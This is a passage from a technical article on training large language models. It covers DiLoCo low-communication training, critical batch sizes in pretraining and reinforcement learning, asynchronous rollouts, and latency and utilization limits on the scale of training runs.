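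DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), introduced by Arthur Douillard's team in 2023, adapts it to language models by adding a second optimizer. With M workers, a total batch of B tokens and H updates between exchanges, it works like this:

```
repeat until the token budget runs out:
    each worker m, in parallel:
        copy the shared weights:  w_m = w
        repeat H times:
            g   = gradient at w_m on B/M new tokens
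            w_m = inner_update(w_m, g)
        d_m = w - w_m
    d = average of d_m over all M workers
    w = outer_update(w, d)
```

The inner update is usually AdamW. The outer update applies SGD with momentum, using the average change, d, as the gradient. If the outer update only subtracted d, it would average the workers' weights, as in local SGD.

### Fewer exchanges, the same tokens

The workers communicate only when they average their changes, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated how fast the network between workers would have to be for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the bandwidth at which chips spend 50% or 95% of their time computing:

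| Method | For 50% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 324 gigabits per second | 687 |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 10 updates | 49 | 391 |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 100 updates | 4.3 | 72 |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 300 updates | 1.7 | 28 |

DiLoCo reduces how often workers communicate, but not the number of tokens or sequential updates. Kimi K2 took about 230,000 updates. With DiLoCo at the same total batch and an exchange every 100 updates, its workers would exchange weights only about 2,300 times, but each would still make about 230,000 sequential updates. The run gets shorter only if each update takes less time or the total batch grows.

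### What averaging loses

Between exchanges, each worker trains on different text and its weights drift away from the others'. This drift would not hurt training with plain SGD and a loss that has the same curvature everywhere, because the gradient would then be a linear function of the weights. The average of the gradients at M different points would equal the gradient at the average point, so the workers' average would follow the same path as a single run with batch B and the same learning rate. Local SGD would match the large batch with far less communication, but would not learn more per token.

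Real losses have uneven curvature, and AdamW scales each worker's updates by that worker's own gradients, so the match breaks down as the workers drift. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that the workers' changes are almost at right angles to one another. If eight workers each move their weights a distance of 1 at right angles to one another, the average change has a length of about 0.35 (1/√8).

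Some of the lost length is noise, which averaging is supposed to remove, but some is probably learning. If one worker learns something from its text that the other seven did not see in theirs, averaging divides the resulting change by eight.

A larger outer learning rate can make up for the length lost in averaging. Charles and colleagues found that the best outer rate rises with the number of workers. Douillard and colleagues instead average the lengths and directions of the changes separately. For a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 workers, this raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text benchmarks and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image benchmarks. Their method cannot restore learning lost by averaging the directions.

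*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as a problem of merging separately trained models, for which methods that reduce interference already exist. Douillard and colleagues tried several such methods, which did worse than averaging. They suggest that these methods suit models that have trained apart for a long time on different kinds of data, whereas DiLoCo's workers merge part of the model at almost every step.

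### Loss by number of workers

Charles and colleagues trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, with an exchange every 30 updates. They tuned the learning rates and the total batch size separately for each number of workers. For models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, they used settings extrapolated from the smaller ones. The table gives some of the final losses:

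| Parameters | Data parallelism | DiLoCo, 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 3.167 | 3.162 | 3.182 | 3.213 | 3.265 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested |

More workers generally mean a higher loss, but the increase shrinks as models grow. According to the law that Charles and colleagues fitted to the data-parallel losses, eight workers training a model with 90 million parameters reached about the same loss as data parallelism would have with half the compute. At 2.4 billion parameters, they did as well as data parallelism would have with 80% of the compute.

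Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo with two workers beats data parallelism for large models. The margin at 10 billion parameters is 0.004, based on one run of each method. Bergsma and colleagues saw a standard deviation of up to 0.003 between random seeds on a much smaller model, so the evidence that the two methods perform about equally well is stronger than the evidence that DiLoCo wins.

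The interval between exchanges has a fairly small effect on the loss. Charles and colleagues tried intervals from 1 to 300 updates. Exchanging after every update gave the worst loss, possibly because they had not retuned the inner learning rate for it. At longer intervals, the loss rose slowly as the interval grew, and more slowly for larger models. The ranking of methods also held when they trained on 4 and 16 times as many tokens per parameter, as developers of small, heavily used models often do.

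### One worker

DiLoCo with a single worker saves no communication. It is ordinary training with an extra momentum step every 30 updates, yet it beat data parallelism at every size in the main sweep, by 0.1% to 0.4%. Doubling or quadrupling the batch greatly worsened data parallelism's results but hardly affected those of one-worker DiLoCo.

This gain in statistical efficiency comes from the outer optimizer, which a developer with one data center could also use. One-worker DiLoCo is therefore a fairer baseline than data parallelism for measuring how much infrequent exchanges raise the loss. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss with eight workers was 1.5% higher than with one-worker DiLoCo and 1.1% higher than with data parallelism.

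### Many workers or one very large batch

At small total batches, data parallelism and one-worker DiLoCo did best. As the total batch grew, data parallelism fell behind DiLoCo with two and four workers, and eventually behind DiLoCo with eight. Under the power laws that Charles and colleagues fitted, the best total batch for a 2.4-billion-parameter model is 1.7 times as large for one-worker DiLoCo as for data parallelism, 2.5 times as large with two workers, 3.3 times with four and 3.5 times with eight.

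A larger best batch can come with lower statistical efficiency. With eight workers, the run needs 3.5 times fewer sequential updates than data parallelism at its own best batch, but it ends with a higher loss on the same tokens. The best batch also grows much more slowly than the number of workers. Under the joint law for all worker counts, the best total batch only about doubles when the number of workers grows eightfold, so each worker's share falls to about a quarter.

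Local steps therefore look most useful when a developer is already using a batch well above its best size, has only a few workers and is training a large model. However, these experiments used AdamW as the baseline, and a large-batch run with Muon would be harder to beat.

Muon can also serve as DiLoCo's inner optimizer, and a 2025 method called MuLoCo combines the two with compressed exchanges. Muon's full advantage may not carry over, because it seems to grow with the batch size and each DiLoCo worker computes its updates from only a share of the total batch. But DiLoCo with AdamW has trouble with heavy compression. Douillard and colleagues found that cutting each exchanged number from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by only 0.09%, while cutting it to 2 bits raised the loss by 32%. They name MuLoCo as a more advanced compression scheme worth exploring.

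### The gain in hardware utilization

DiLoCo's clearest benefit is keeping chips busy over slow links. In the simulation by Charles and colleagues, when eight sites train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over links of 72 gigabits per second, DiLoCo with an exchange every 100 updates keeps the chips computing 95% of the time. Data parallelism needs 324 gigabits per second to reach 50%, so at 72 it would reach about 11% if its speed is proportional to bandwidth. Even if DiLoCo's statistical efficiency were only 80%, multiplying it by the 95% computing time would give 76%, nearly seven times data parallelism's 11%. Within a single data center, where fast links could keep data parallelism at 95% too, the same 80% would make DiLoCo slower.

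Hardware failures are a second reason to make workers less dependent on one another. In ordinary data parallelism, one failed chip can stop the whole cluster. Douillard and colleagues let each worker continue on its own while a central program merges the model in 24 pieces, one per step, from whichever workers respond in time. They simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, or one failure somewhere every 26 seconds. With eight workers, the cluster did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for data parallelism, even when it could drop failed chips and continue with the rest.

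Douillard and colleagues call this share goodput, but unlike the goodput defined earlier, it leaves out statistical efficiency. To check how well a model learned, they trained one with 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens under the same simulated failures. It averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 69.7 for data parallelism.

A token overhead of 10% or 20% could easily go unnoticed in such averages, because results on individual benchmarks are so uneven. After some further training, the 5-billion-parameter DiLoCo model from a run without failures scored lower than the data-parallel model on a knowledge benchmark (18.6 versus 21.4) but higher on a mathematics benchmark (35.4 versus 23.8).

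Another experiment tested whether a run could use spare chips that are available only part of the time. Four workers did half of the total compute for a 2-billion-parameter model, and twelve more joined them for the other half. The run took 62% as long as with four workers throughout, almost exactly the ideal 62.5%. Data parallelism with the same extra chips took 80% as long, because exchanges were slower and adding new chips took time.

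*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes synchronization further by letting workers continue with slightly different weights. Chips wait less, but larger differences between the workers' weights can make training less stable.

### The compute penalty across many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods. Large companies can link their own clusters, and communities can train models together over the internet. The penalty for adding workers matters far more for community training, which could involve thousands of workers, than for linked company clusters, which involve only a handful.

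Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) used results from Charles and colleagues to estimate that going from one worker to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. What Epoch AI calls a naive extrapolation of this trend suggests that 10,000 workers would need about six times the compute of a centralized run to reach the same performance.

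The estimate is probably too high for a few large sites. In the same comparison between one and eight workers, the factor falls from about 1.9 at 90 million parameters to 1.35 at 2.4 billion. At 10 billion parameters, four workers needed about 10% more compute than one, while Epoch AI's trend implies 31%. For thousands of workers, the sixfold figure is little more than a guess, because Douillard and colleagues tested at most 16. With 16 workers, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 33.6 on image benchmarks, compared with 37.6 with eight workers and 38.2 with data parallelism. They expect larger models and longer runs to narrow that gap.

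Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a training run that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites. If Epoch AI's trend holds, twelve workers would need about 1.6 times the compute, though the results for larger models suggest a smaller increase. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

The largest company run described in detail is smaller, at 12 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) reports training the model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization. Almost all of that speed-up comes from better hardware utilization, since conventional training would have spent most of its time waiting for the network.

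Volunteer networks have much slower links. Epoch AI calculates that ordinary data parallelism over home connections of 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. Exchanging updates only once every 500 steps would cut that to about ten years, so these projects also compress what they send. The company Prime Intellect and outside contributors trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens, exchanging 8-bit numbers once every 100 updates. Its workers computed for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing.

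By December 2025, Covenant AI was training a 72-billion-parameter model this way on the largest active network that Epoch AI could find. The network's effective speed was about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, roughly 1/300 of a leading data center's.

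## Batch size in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at tasks, making the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely, whereas pretraining teaches it to predict existing text. Developers use RL after pretraining to teach language models to reason, write code and operate computers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 model to o3. Large batches lose efficiency in RL too, but the gradients are noisier, and each update needs attempts that the model generates one token at a time.

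### One score for many actions

In pretraining, a text of 10,000 tokens contains 10,000 separate lessons, because the model sees the right answer after every token. In RL, a model that writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem may get a single score, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The basic gradient estimate for one attempt is

gradient = score × sum over all actions of the gradient of log(probability of the action)

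For a language model, each token is an action, and training on a correct attempt makes every token in it more likely, including wrong turns that the model later corrected. Only an average over many attempts shows which tokens helped.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give an upper limit on this noise. If scores lie between 0 and 1,

noise scale ≤ CH / |G|² − 1

where H is the number of actions, G is the true gradient and C caps the average squared length of one action's gradient. Attempts ten times as long may therefore need batches up to ten times as large, provided the true gradient does not shrink as well. The actual noise could grow more slowly than the limit.

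The data also depend on the current model. Each update changes the model's behavior, so old attempts gradually stop representing it, and a developer cannot prepare the training data in advance.

### Noise in games

The first large measurements came from games. McCandlish and colleagues expected larger noise scales where rewards are rare or come late, and their results for game-playing agents broadly agreed. The critical batch size was about 3 million observations for one-against-one Dota 2 and more than 10 million for the full five-against-five game. The second figure is a lower bound based on the batch size OpenAI's Dota team was already using, because a sweep would have taken too much compute.

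Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, isolated the effect of late rewards. Their agent labelled one handwritten digit per step and got an immediate reward for a correct label, so each reward really depended on one action. They then spread the credit for each reward over roughly the last h actions, with h from 1 to 256. In theory, the covariance of the gradient becomes

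Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the noise in the task itself and Π is the noise from crediting the wrong actions. For large h, the variance grows in proportion to h, and a batch larger by the same factor cancels the increase. In the experiments, the number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy did rise almost linearly with h, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large models. Hilton and colleagues did not measure critical batch sizes directly. They also found that a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on one-against-one Dota 2 as on the digits, and they suggest that the game's longer horizon explains much of the difference.

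OpenAI Five, the agent that beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, trained on batches of 1 to 3 million time steps. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a small test of the effect of batch size. Raising the batch eightfold, from 123,000 to 983,000 time steps, cut the number of updates needed to reach a given skill level by a factor of about 2.5, so the agent needed about 3.2 times as much play. On the standard trade-off curve, that implies a critical batch size of only about 270,000 time steps.

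This probably understates the useful batch size for the whole project, because the test covered roughly the first week of training, the speed-up seemed to increase as the agent improved, and the team did not retune the learning rate for each batch size. The larger batch still saved time, since a second agent trained with it in two months and the team estimated that the smaller batch would have taken at least five.

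### Prompts and rollouts

When language models train on tasks with checkable answers, one complete attempt is called a rollout. The model receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and writes a solution, and a program checks the answer. For each update, the developer picks P prompts and has the model attempt each one G times:

batch size = P × G rollouts

GRPO, a popular method, compares attempts at the same prompt. If 4 of 16 are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. GRPO then divides these values by the spread of the scores. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the group contributes nothing.

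Khatri and colleagues used 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts per update. They limited each rollout to about 14,300 generated tokens, so an update could include up to 11 million tokens but only 768 scores.

The clearest sweep of total batch size comes from a team at the Chinese company Tencent, in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* The team trained a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters on 4,853 problems. It used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The target was 77% accuracy on two years of a mathematics competition, and the number of GPUs was the same throughout:

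| Rollouts per batch | Updates to target | Rollouts used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,000 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 4,096 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

From 1,024 to 8,192 rollouts, each doubling of the batch halved the number of updates needed to reach the target accuracy. The next doubling cut updates only from 15 to 12, so the run needed 60% more rollouts in total. The real change was probably less abrupt, because the team tested accuracy only occasionally. Infrequent testing can hide sizeable differences between runs with equal update counts, and the run with 16,384 rollouts was already 2.6 points above the target when the team recorded its count. With PPO, another RL method, and a different model, learning per rollout stayed steady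 up to a batch of 2,048 but was lower at 4,096.

The learning rate mattered as much as it does in pretraining. Doubling the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 rollouts without raising the learning rate made the run use 67% more rollouts and take 42% longer.

Khatri and colleagues found a different pattern in longer runs with an 8-billion-parameter model. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the score on held-out problems as GPU-hours increased:

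| Rollouts per batch | Highest score the curve approaches | GPU-hours to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |

By these fits, a run with 768 rollouts per batch makes 97% of its eventual gain within 16,000 GPU-hours, while a run with 2,048 makes only 66%. The larger batch eventually scores higher, but the smaller one is better for a developer with a small budget. The difference of 0.035 between the highest scores exceeds the 0.02 margin of error that Khatri and colleagues estimated from repeated runs. The larger batch's slow start may be partly avoidable. Khatri and colleagues list a single constant learning rate, and if they kept it for the larger batch, they repeated the mistake that made the Tencent team use 67% more rollouts.

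### More prompts or more attempts at each

For a fixed total batch size, the split between prompts and rollouts per prompt matters little over a narrow range. The Tencent team got similar learning curves with 8 and 16 rollouts per prompt, and Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between 8 and 32.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, searched a much wider range, from 8 to 2,048 rollouts per problem and from 32 to 1,024 problems per batch, using about 120,000 GPU-hours on three base models. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off, at about 512 for problems the model could already solve 30–60% of the time. On these problems, varying the number of rollouts changed the final score by 9.2%, and varying the number of problems per batch changed it by 1.9%. On hard problems, which the model solved at most 6% of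 the time, the effects were 3.1% and 2.2%.

Small groups waste attempts on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has a 66% chance of containing no correct answer, in which case the model learns nothing from it. With 64 rollouts, the chance is 4%. But very large groups use compute on problems the model still can't solve, which is why Cheng and colleagues found a smaller optimal group size for hard problems. Their models also trained on the same few thousand problems many times, so adding problems to a batch brought in little new material. With only 500 training problems, the best group size fell from 512 to 256.

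The gain from using more rollouts per prompt varies a lot between tasks. In *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026), going from 1 to 64 gave only small improvements on two standard sets of mathematics problems. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), going from 16 to 64 raised the score on one task from 0.18 to 0.65, but 128 gave 0.55.

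### Reducing noise with a critic

A developer can also reduce the noise in each rollout. PPO usually trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate from a partial attempt how well it will end. Tokens that raise the estimate get more credit. Wei and colleagues describe the result by how closely a batch's gradient points in the true direction, where 1 is a perfect match:

expected match ≈ c / √(1 + noise scale / B)

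A critic lowers the noise scale, but its errors also lower c, the best match that any batch size can reach. PPO should therefore do better at small batches and GRPO at large ones. Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 runs. The table gives results for two simulated control tasks, with a moderate reliance on the critic. It shows the batch size, in attempts, from which GRPO was ahead or level:

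| Task | 5 actions | 25 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 (ahead) | 1,024 (ahead) | 65,536 (level) |
| HalfCheetah | 16 (ahead) | 16,384 (level) | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |

The batch size needed without a critic grew enormously with task length. The pattern was weaker in language models. With the same critic setting, GRPO matched PPO at 1,024 rollouts on mathematics problems and at 2,048 on long command-line tasks. The second figure is rough because it comes from one training run per setting and only three batch sizes.

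### Waiting for the longest rollout

A pretraining step can process all the tokens in a batch at once because the text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate each rollout in order, since each token depends on the ones before it. With more chips, it can generate more rollouts in parallel, but a single long rollout will not finish much sooner.

This limits the number of updates. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues took 7,400 updates. If each update had to wait for a rollout of 14,300 tokens, generated at 50 tokens per second, each wait would last 4.8 minutes, and the waits alone would total about 25 days. With the 65,536-token limit that Wei and colleagues set for command-line tasks, they would total about 112 days, not counting the time that commands take to run.

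Waiting also leaves chips idle. According to *Seer* (2025), the phase when only the slowest rollouts are still running can take nearly half of total rollout time.

Asynchronous training avoids the wait by having some chips generate rollouts continuously while others update the model with whatever has finished. Khatri and colleagues used 64 GPUs for generation and 16 for training. They sent new weights to the generating GPUs after every update, even in the middle of a rollout, and paused the training GPUs if they got eight updates ahead. This setup reached about the same final score as a more conventional one that alternated between generation and training, but used less compute.

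Reinforcement learning can suffer from stale data, generated by an older version of the model. OpenAI Five's games lasted up to two hours, and early in the project the data could be thousands of gradient steps old by the time the team used it. A lag of about eight versions slowed learning considerably, and the final system aimed for a lag of zero or one.

For language models, the evidence on short lags is more reassuring. *DORA* (2026) reports that rollouts one version old were correct 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for fresh ones, but the gap vanished among problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems take longer to answer, so an update is more likely to arrive before the model finishes. This shows that slightly old models write equally good answers, but not that those answers are equally good for training.

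Longer lags can make training collapse. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and varied how many updates passed before the rollout workers received new weights. The highest stable learning rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to this lag. They used plain GRPO, without the corrections for stale data that Khatri and colleagues applied, so other methods may tolerate longer lags.

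### Using more chips

The lag gives developers a reason to use extra chips for larger batches. If rollouts take ten minutes and the trainers update once a minute, the weights change ten times during a rollout. With four times the chips and the same batch size, the trainers could update every 15 seconds, but the weights would then change 40 times. If the rule Song and colleagues found also holds for this kind of lag, a run already at its stability limit would have to cut its learning rate to a quarter, which would cancel the gain from faster updates. Using the extra chips to quadruple the batch size instead would keep the lag at ten updates.

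Larger batches also make rollout generation more efficient. Chips generating different rollouts have no gradients to exchange. Even on a fixed number of chips, generating more rollouts at once takes less time per rollout, because each chip reads the model's weights from memory once per token position and can use them for many rollouts. In the Tencent team's PPO runs, a batch four times as large took only 1.74 times as long to generate, while the time for the training step grew in proportion to the batch size.

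A developer using several hundred rollouts per batch can therefore use more chips efficiently by enlarging the batch. But the returns diminish, as they do in pretraining, and in the Tencent team's sweep this happened beyond about 8,000 rollouts. With as many rollouts per GPU as Khatri and colleagues used, a batch of that size would occupy about 850 GPUs, though a larger model would need more.

The limit is likely to be higher for longer and more varied tasks. The Tencent team's problem set was so small that a batch of 32,768 rollouts, with eight per prompt, used 4,096 of the 4,853 problems in one update. On the command-line tasks, Wei and colleagues stopped at 2,048 rollouts, too few to show where larger batches stop helping.

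## Whether batch size caps the size of training runs

Pretraining updates happen one after another, as reinforcement learning updates do, though they do not have to wait for the model to generate its attempts. Some researchers conclude from this that there is a limit to how large a training run anyone could complete in a few months, however many chips they had.

### The argument in premises

1. A training run has to finish within months.
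2. Weight updates happen in sequence, because each one starts from the weights that the previous one produced.
3. Each update takes some minimum time, however many chips share the work.
4. Larger batches cannot replace updates indefinitely, because a batch far above the critical size learns little more than a smaller one.

The first three premises limit the number of updates in a run, and the fourth limits how much the model can learn from those updates. Larger runs need more updates, so at some size a run would need more than the limit allows. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that network delays limit training runs to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

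The second premise is close to a definition of gradient descent. Even in DiLoCo, where workers train separately for many updates, each worker still makes a long sequence of updates. The other three premises are disputable, and the fourth matters most, because the estimates change by factors of hundreds or thousands depending on how much the useful batch size grows.

### More compute needs more updates

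Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run with ten times the compute trains on 3.16 times as many tokens (the square root of ten). If the useful batch size grows as D^0.47, where D is the number of tokens, the batch can be 1.72 times as large at the same token overhead. The run then needs 1.84 times as many updates (3.16 / 1.72). With a hundred times the compute, it needs 3.4 times as many.

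The exponent comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose law also needs a correction to its units. Their coefficient of 22.91 applies to batches in sequences of 512 tokens and data in millions of tokens. With both in tokens, as in Epoch AI's version, the law is

B_20 = 17.75 × D^0.47

The earlier calculation used the larger coefficient with both quantities in tokens, which overstated the 20% batch size by about 29%. The correction raises Kimi K2's estimated overhead from 37% to 48% and DeepSeek-V4 Pro's from 52% to 67%. It does not affect the exponent.

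Now suppose that the number of updates, S, cannot rise at all. Let D be the tokens the run would need with very small batches, and let x be the batch size divided by B_crit. On the standard trade-off curve the run uses D × (1 + x) tokens, in batches of x × B_crit, so

S = D × (1 + x) / (x × B_crit(D))

Rearranging gives

x / (1 + x) = D / (S × B_crit(D))

Here x is the overhead. The left side is 1/6 when the overhead is 20%, and it approaches 1 as the batch grows but never reaches it. With S fixed, the right side grows as D^0.53, or equivalently as effective compute to the power 0.265, where effective compute counts only the tokens that a small-batch run would need.

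| Effective compute | x / (1 + x) | Token overhead | Batch size | Compute spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.17 | 20% | 1× | 1× |
| 10× | 0.31 | 44% | 3.8× | 12× |
| 100× | 0.56 | 130% | 19× | 190× |
| 500× | 0.87 | 640% | 138× | 3,100× |
| 860× | 1 | no batch is large enough | | |

At 20% overhead, a run takes six times as many updates as it would with exact gradients. The minimum number of updates, reached with exact gradients, grows with the size of the run and is six times as large at about 860 times the effective compute. A run of that size would need an exact gradient at every step to finish in the same number of updates as the original run.

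The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The trade-off curve holds for batches well above the critical size, where high learning rates can make real runs unstable.
- The useful batch size keeps growing as D^0.47 in runs thousands of times longer than those Zhang and colleagues measured.
- Developers keep to 20 tokens per parameter.
- The optimizer does not improve, and the batch size stays constant during the run.
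- An update takes as long for a huge model as it does for a small one.

Small changes to these assumptions change the limit greatly. If the useful batch grows as D^0.58, which is what Zhang and colleagues' data give without their constant term, the limit is about 5,100 times the starting compute instead of 860. If it grows only as the cube root of D, the limit is about 220 times. Starting from an overhead of 50% lowers the limit from 860 times to 63, and starting from 5% raises it to almost 100,000. An optimizer that doubled the critical batch size, as Muon might, would raise it to about 8,500.

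The limit is a multiple of a starting point, so the calculation also needs an actual number of updates. Beam, the mixture-of-experts model from Reflection, took about 2.4 seconds per update in steady running. At that speed, three months allows 3.3 million updates. Under Zhang and colleagues' law, a dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter with that many updates would reach 20% overhead at about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and beyond about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP no batch would be large enough to finish training in that many updates.

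The assumption about the time per update is the weakest. Halving that time doubles the number of updates, which at constant overhead allows about 14 times as much compute. How fast data can move within and between chips determines whether engineers could keep updates at 2.4 seconds, or shorten them, for a model hundreds of times larger than Beam.

### The utilization threshold

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, worked out how large a run could be before data movement slowed it down. They built a simulator that takes a model size and a deadline, tries the possible mixes of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, and searches for the smallest cluster that finishes in time. They assumed chips never fail, so their results tend to be optimistic.

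Utilization falls in the simulator because each chip's share of the work gets too small. The arithmetic needed to multiply two square matrices grows with the cube of their width, but the memory traffic grows only with the square. An Nvidia H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. At 8-bit precision, the matrices therefore have to be about 900 numbers wide before the arithmetic takes as long as the memory traffic. With smaller matrices, the arithmetic units are idle for part of the time because moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic.

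A run with 100 times the compute and the same deadline needs 100 times the chips, but its model has only ten times the parameters. Unless the batch also grows tenfold, each chip does less arithmetic per update, and engineers have to split the matrices into smaller pieces.

For runs of three months on H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that utilization drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Their closed-form estimate of this threshold is proportional to

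(batch size / number of layers)²

so the result depends heavily on how they expected batches to grow. They assumed that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss. For a dense model, this gives a batch that grows as compute to the power 1/6, from about 4 million tokens at 3 × 10²³ FLOP to about 27 million at 2 × 10²⁸.

Zhang and colleagues' paper appeared days before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's. Its law gives a 20% batch size of about 105 million tokens for a compute-optimal run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, four times what Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. When Epoch AI put the law into the model, the threshold moved from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The threshold moved to 3 × 10³³ FLOP with DeepSeek's law, in which the best batch size grows as compute to the power 0.33. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call that last result rather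 optimistic, partly because DeepSeek trained many of its models on more tokens than is compute-optimal.

A training run can grow past the utilization threshold, but each additional chip becomes less useful, so the developer pays more for the same compute. A developer with enough money could keep scaling up until network delays set an absolute limit.

### The latency wall

Latency is the delay before a signal or calculation starts, and it does not shrink when more chips share the work. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100. Messages between chips add a few microseconds, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used 9 microseconds for the combined delay. One multiplication in current runs usually takes between 1 and 10 milliseconds, so latency hardly matters yet.

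Their limit follows in four steps:

1. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so it needs 20N / B updates.
2. Each update passes forward and backward through L layers, with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, so it takes at least 4 × L × t seconds, where t is the latency.
3. All the updates have to fit into the training time T, so N can be at most T × B / (80 × L × t).
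4. Compute is 120N², so the largest possible run grows with the square of T × B / (L × t).

For a three-month run with a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and 9 microseconds, the largest model has about 400 trillion parameters and training takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The run makes about 2 billion updates of 4 milliseconds each. Even at full utilization, it would need about 2.5 billion chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

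The table shows how the wall moves when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Effect on the wall | New wall (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of 94 million tokens instead of 4 million | × 550 | 1 × 10³⁴ |
| Run of 8.6 months instead of 3 | × 8 | 2 × 10³² |
| Latency of 0.9 microseconds instead of 9 | × 100 | 2 × 10³³ |
| 50 layers instead of 100 | × 4 | 8 × 10³¹ |
| 783 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | ÷ 39 | 5 × 10²⁹ |

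DeepSeek has already trained V4 Pro with batches of up to 94 million tokens. Khona and colleagues increased batches to 50 million and 75 million tokens in their experiments with Muon. The 550-fold gain is roughly the square of 94/4.

The gain assumes that models stay about 100 layers deep. In the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained for the Chinchilla study, depth grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.27. If that trend continued, a run at the wall with a 94-million-token batch would have about 1,000 layers, and the wall would be at about 1.3 × 10³² FLOP, only six or seven times the original estimate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had this growth in mind when they used 4 million tokens and 100 layers, because they expected batch size and depth to rise together and the ratio between them to barely change.

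The batch would not stay at 94 million tokens in a run that large, however. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's general formula gives a latency wall of about 2 × 10³³ FLOP if the batch starts at 4 million tokens at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and grows at the rate in Zhang and colleagues' law, and depth follows the Chinchilla trend. Their own most optimistic case, based on DeepSeek's law, gives 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, but latency would be irrelevant at that scale because the run would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

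### How long a run can last

The three-month deadline is a convention. According to Epoch AI, training runs rarely exceed six months, because hardware and software become obsolete and no company wants to release an outdated model.

Epoch AI has also estimated the longest training run that makes economic sense. A developer who waits before starting gets better algorithms and cheaper chips but has less time left to train. If effective compute per dollar grows at a continuous rate g per year, the best run length is 1/g years. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold, for a combined factor of about 4 a year. That makes g 1.4 and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

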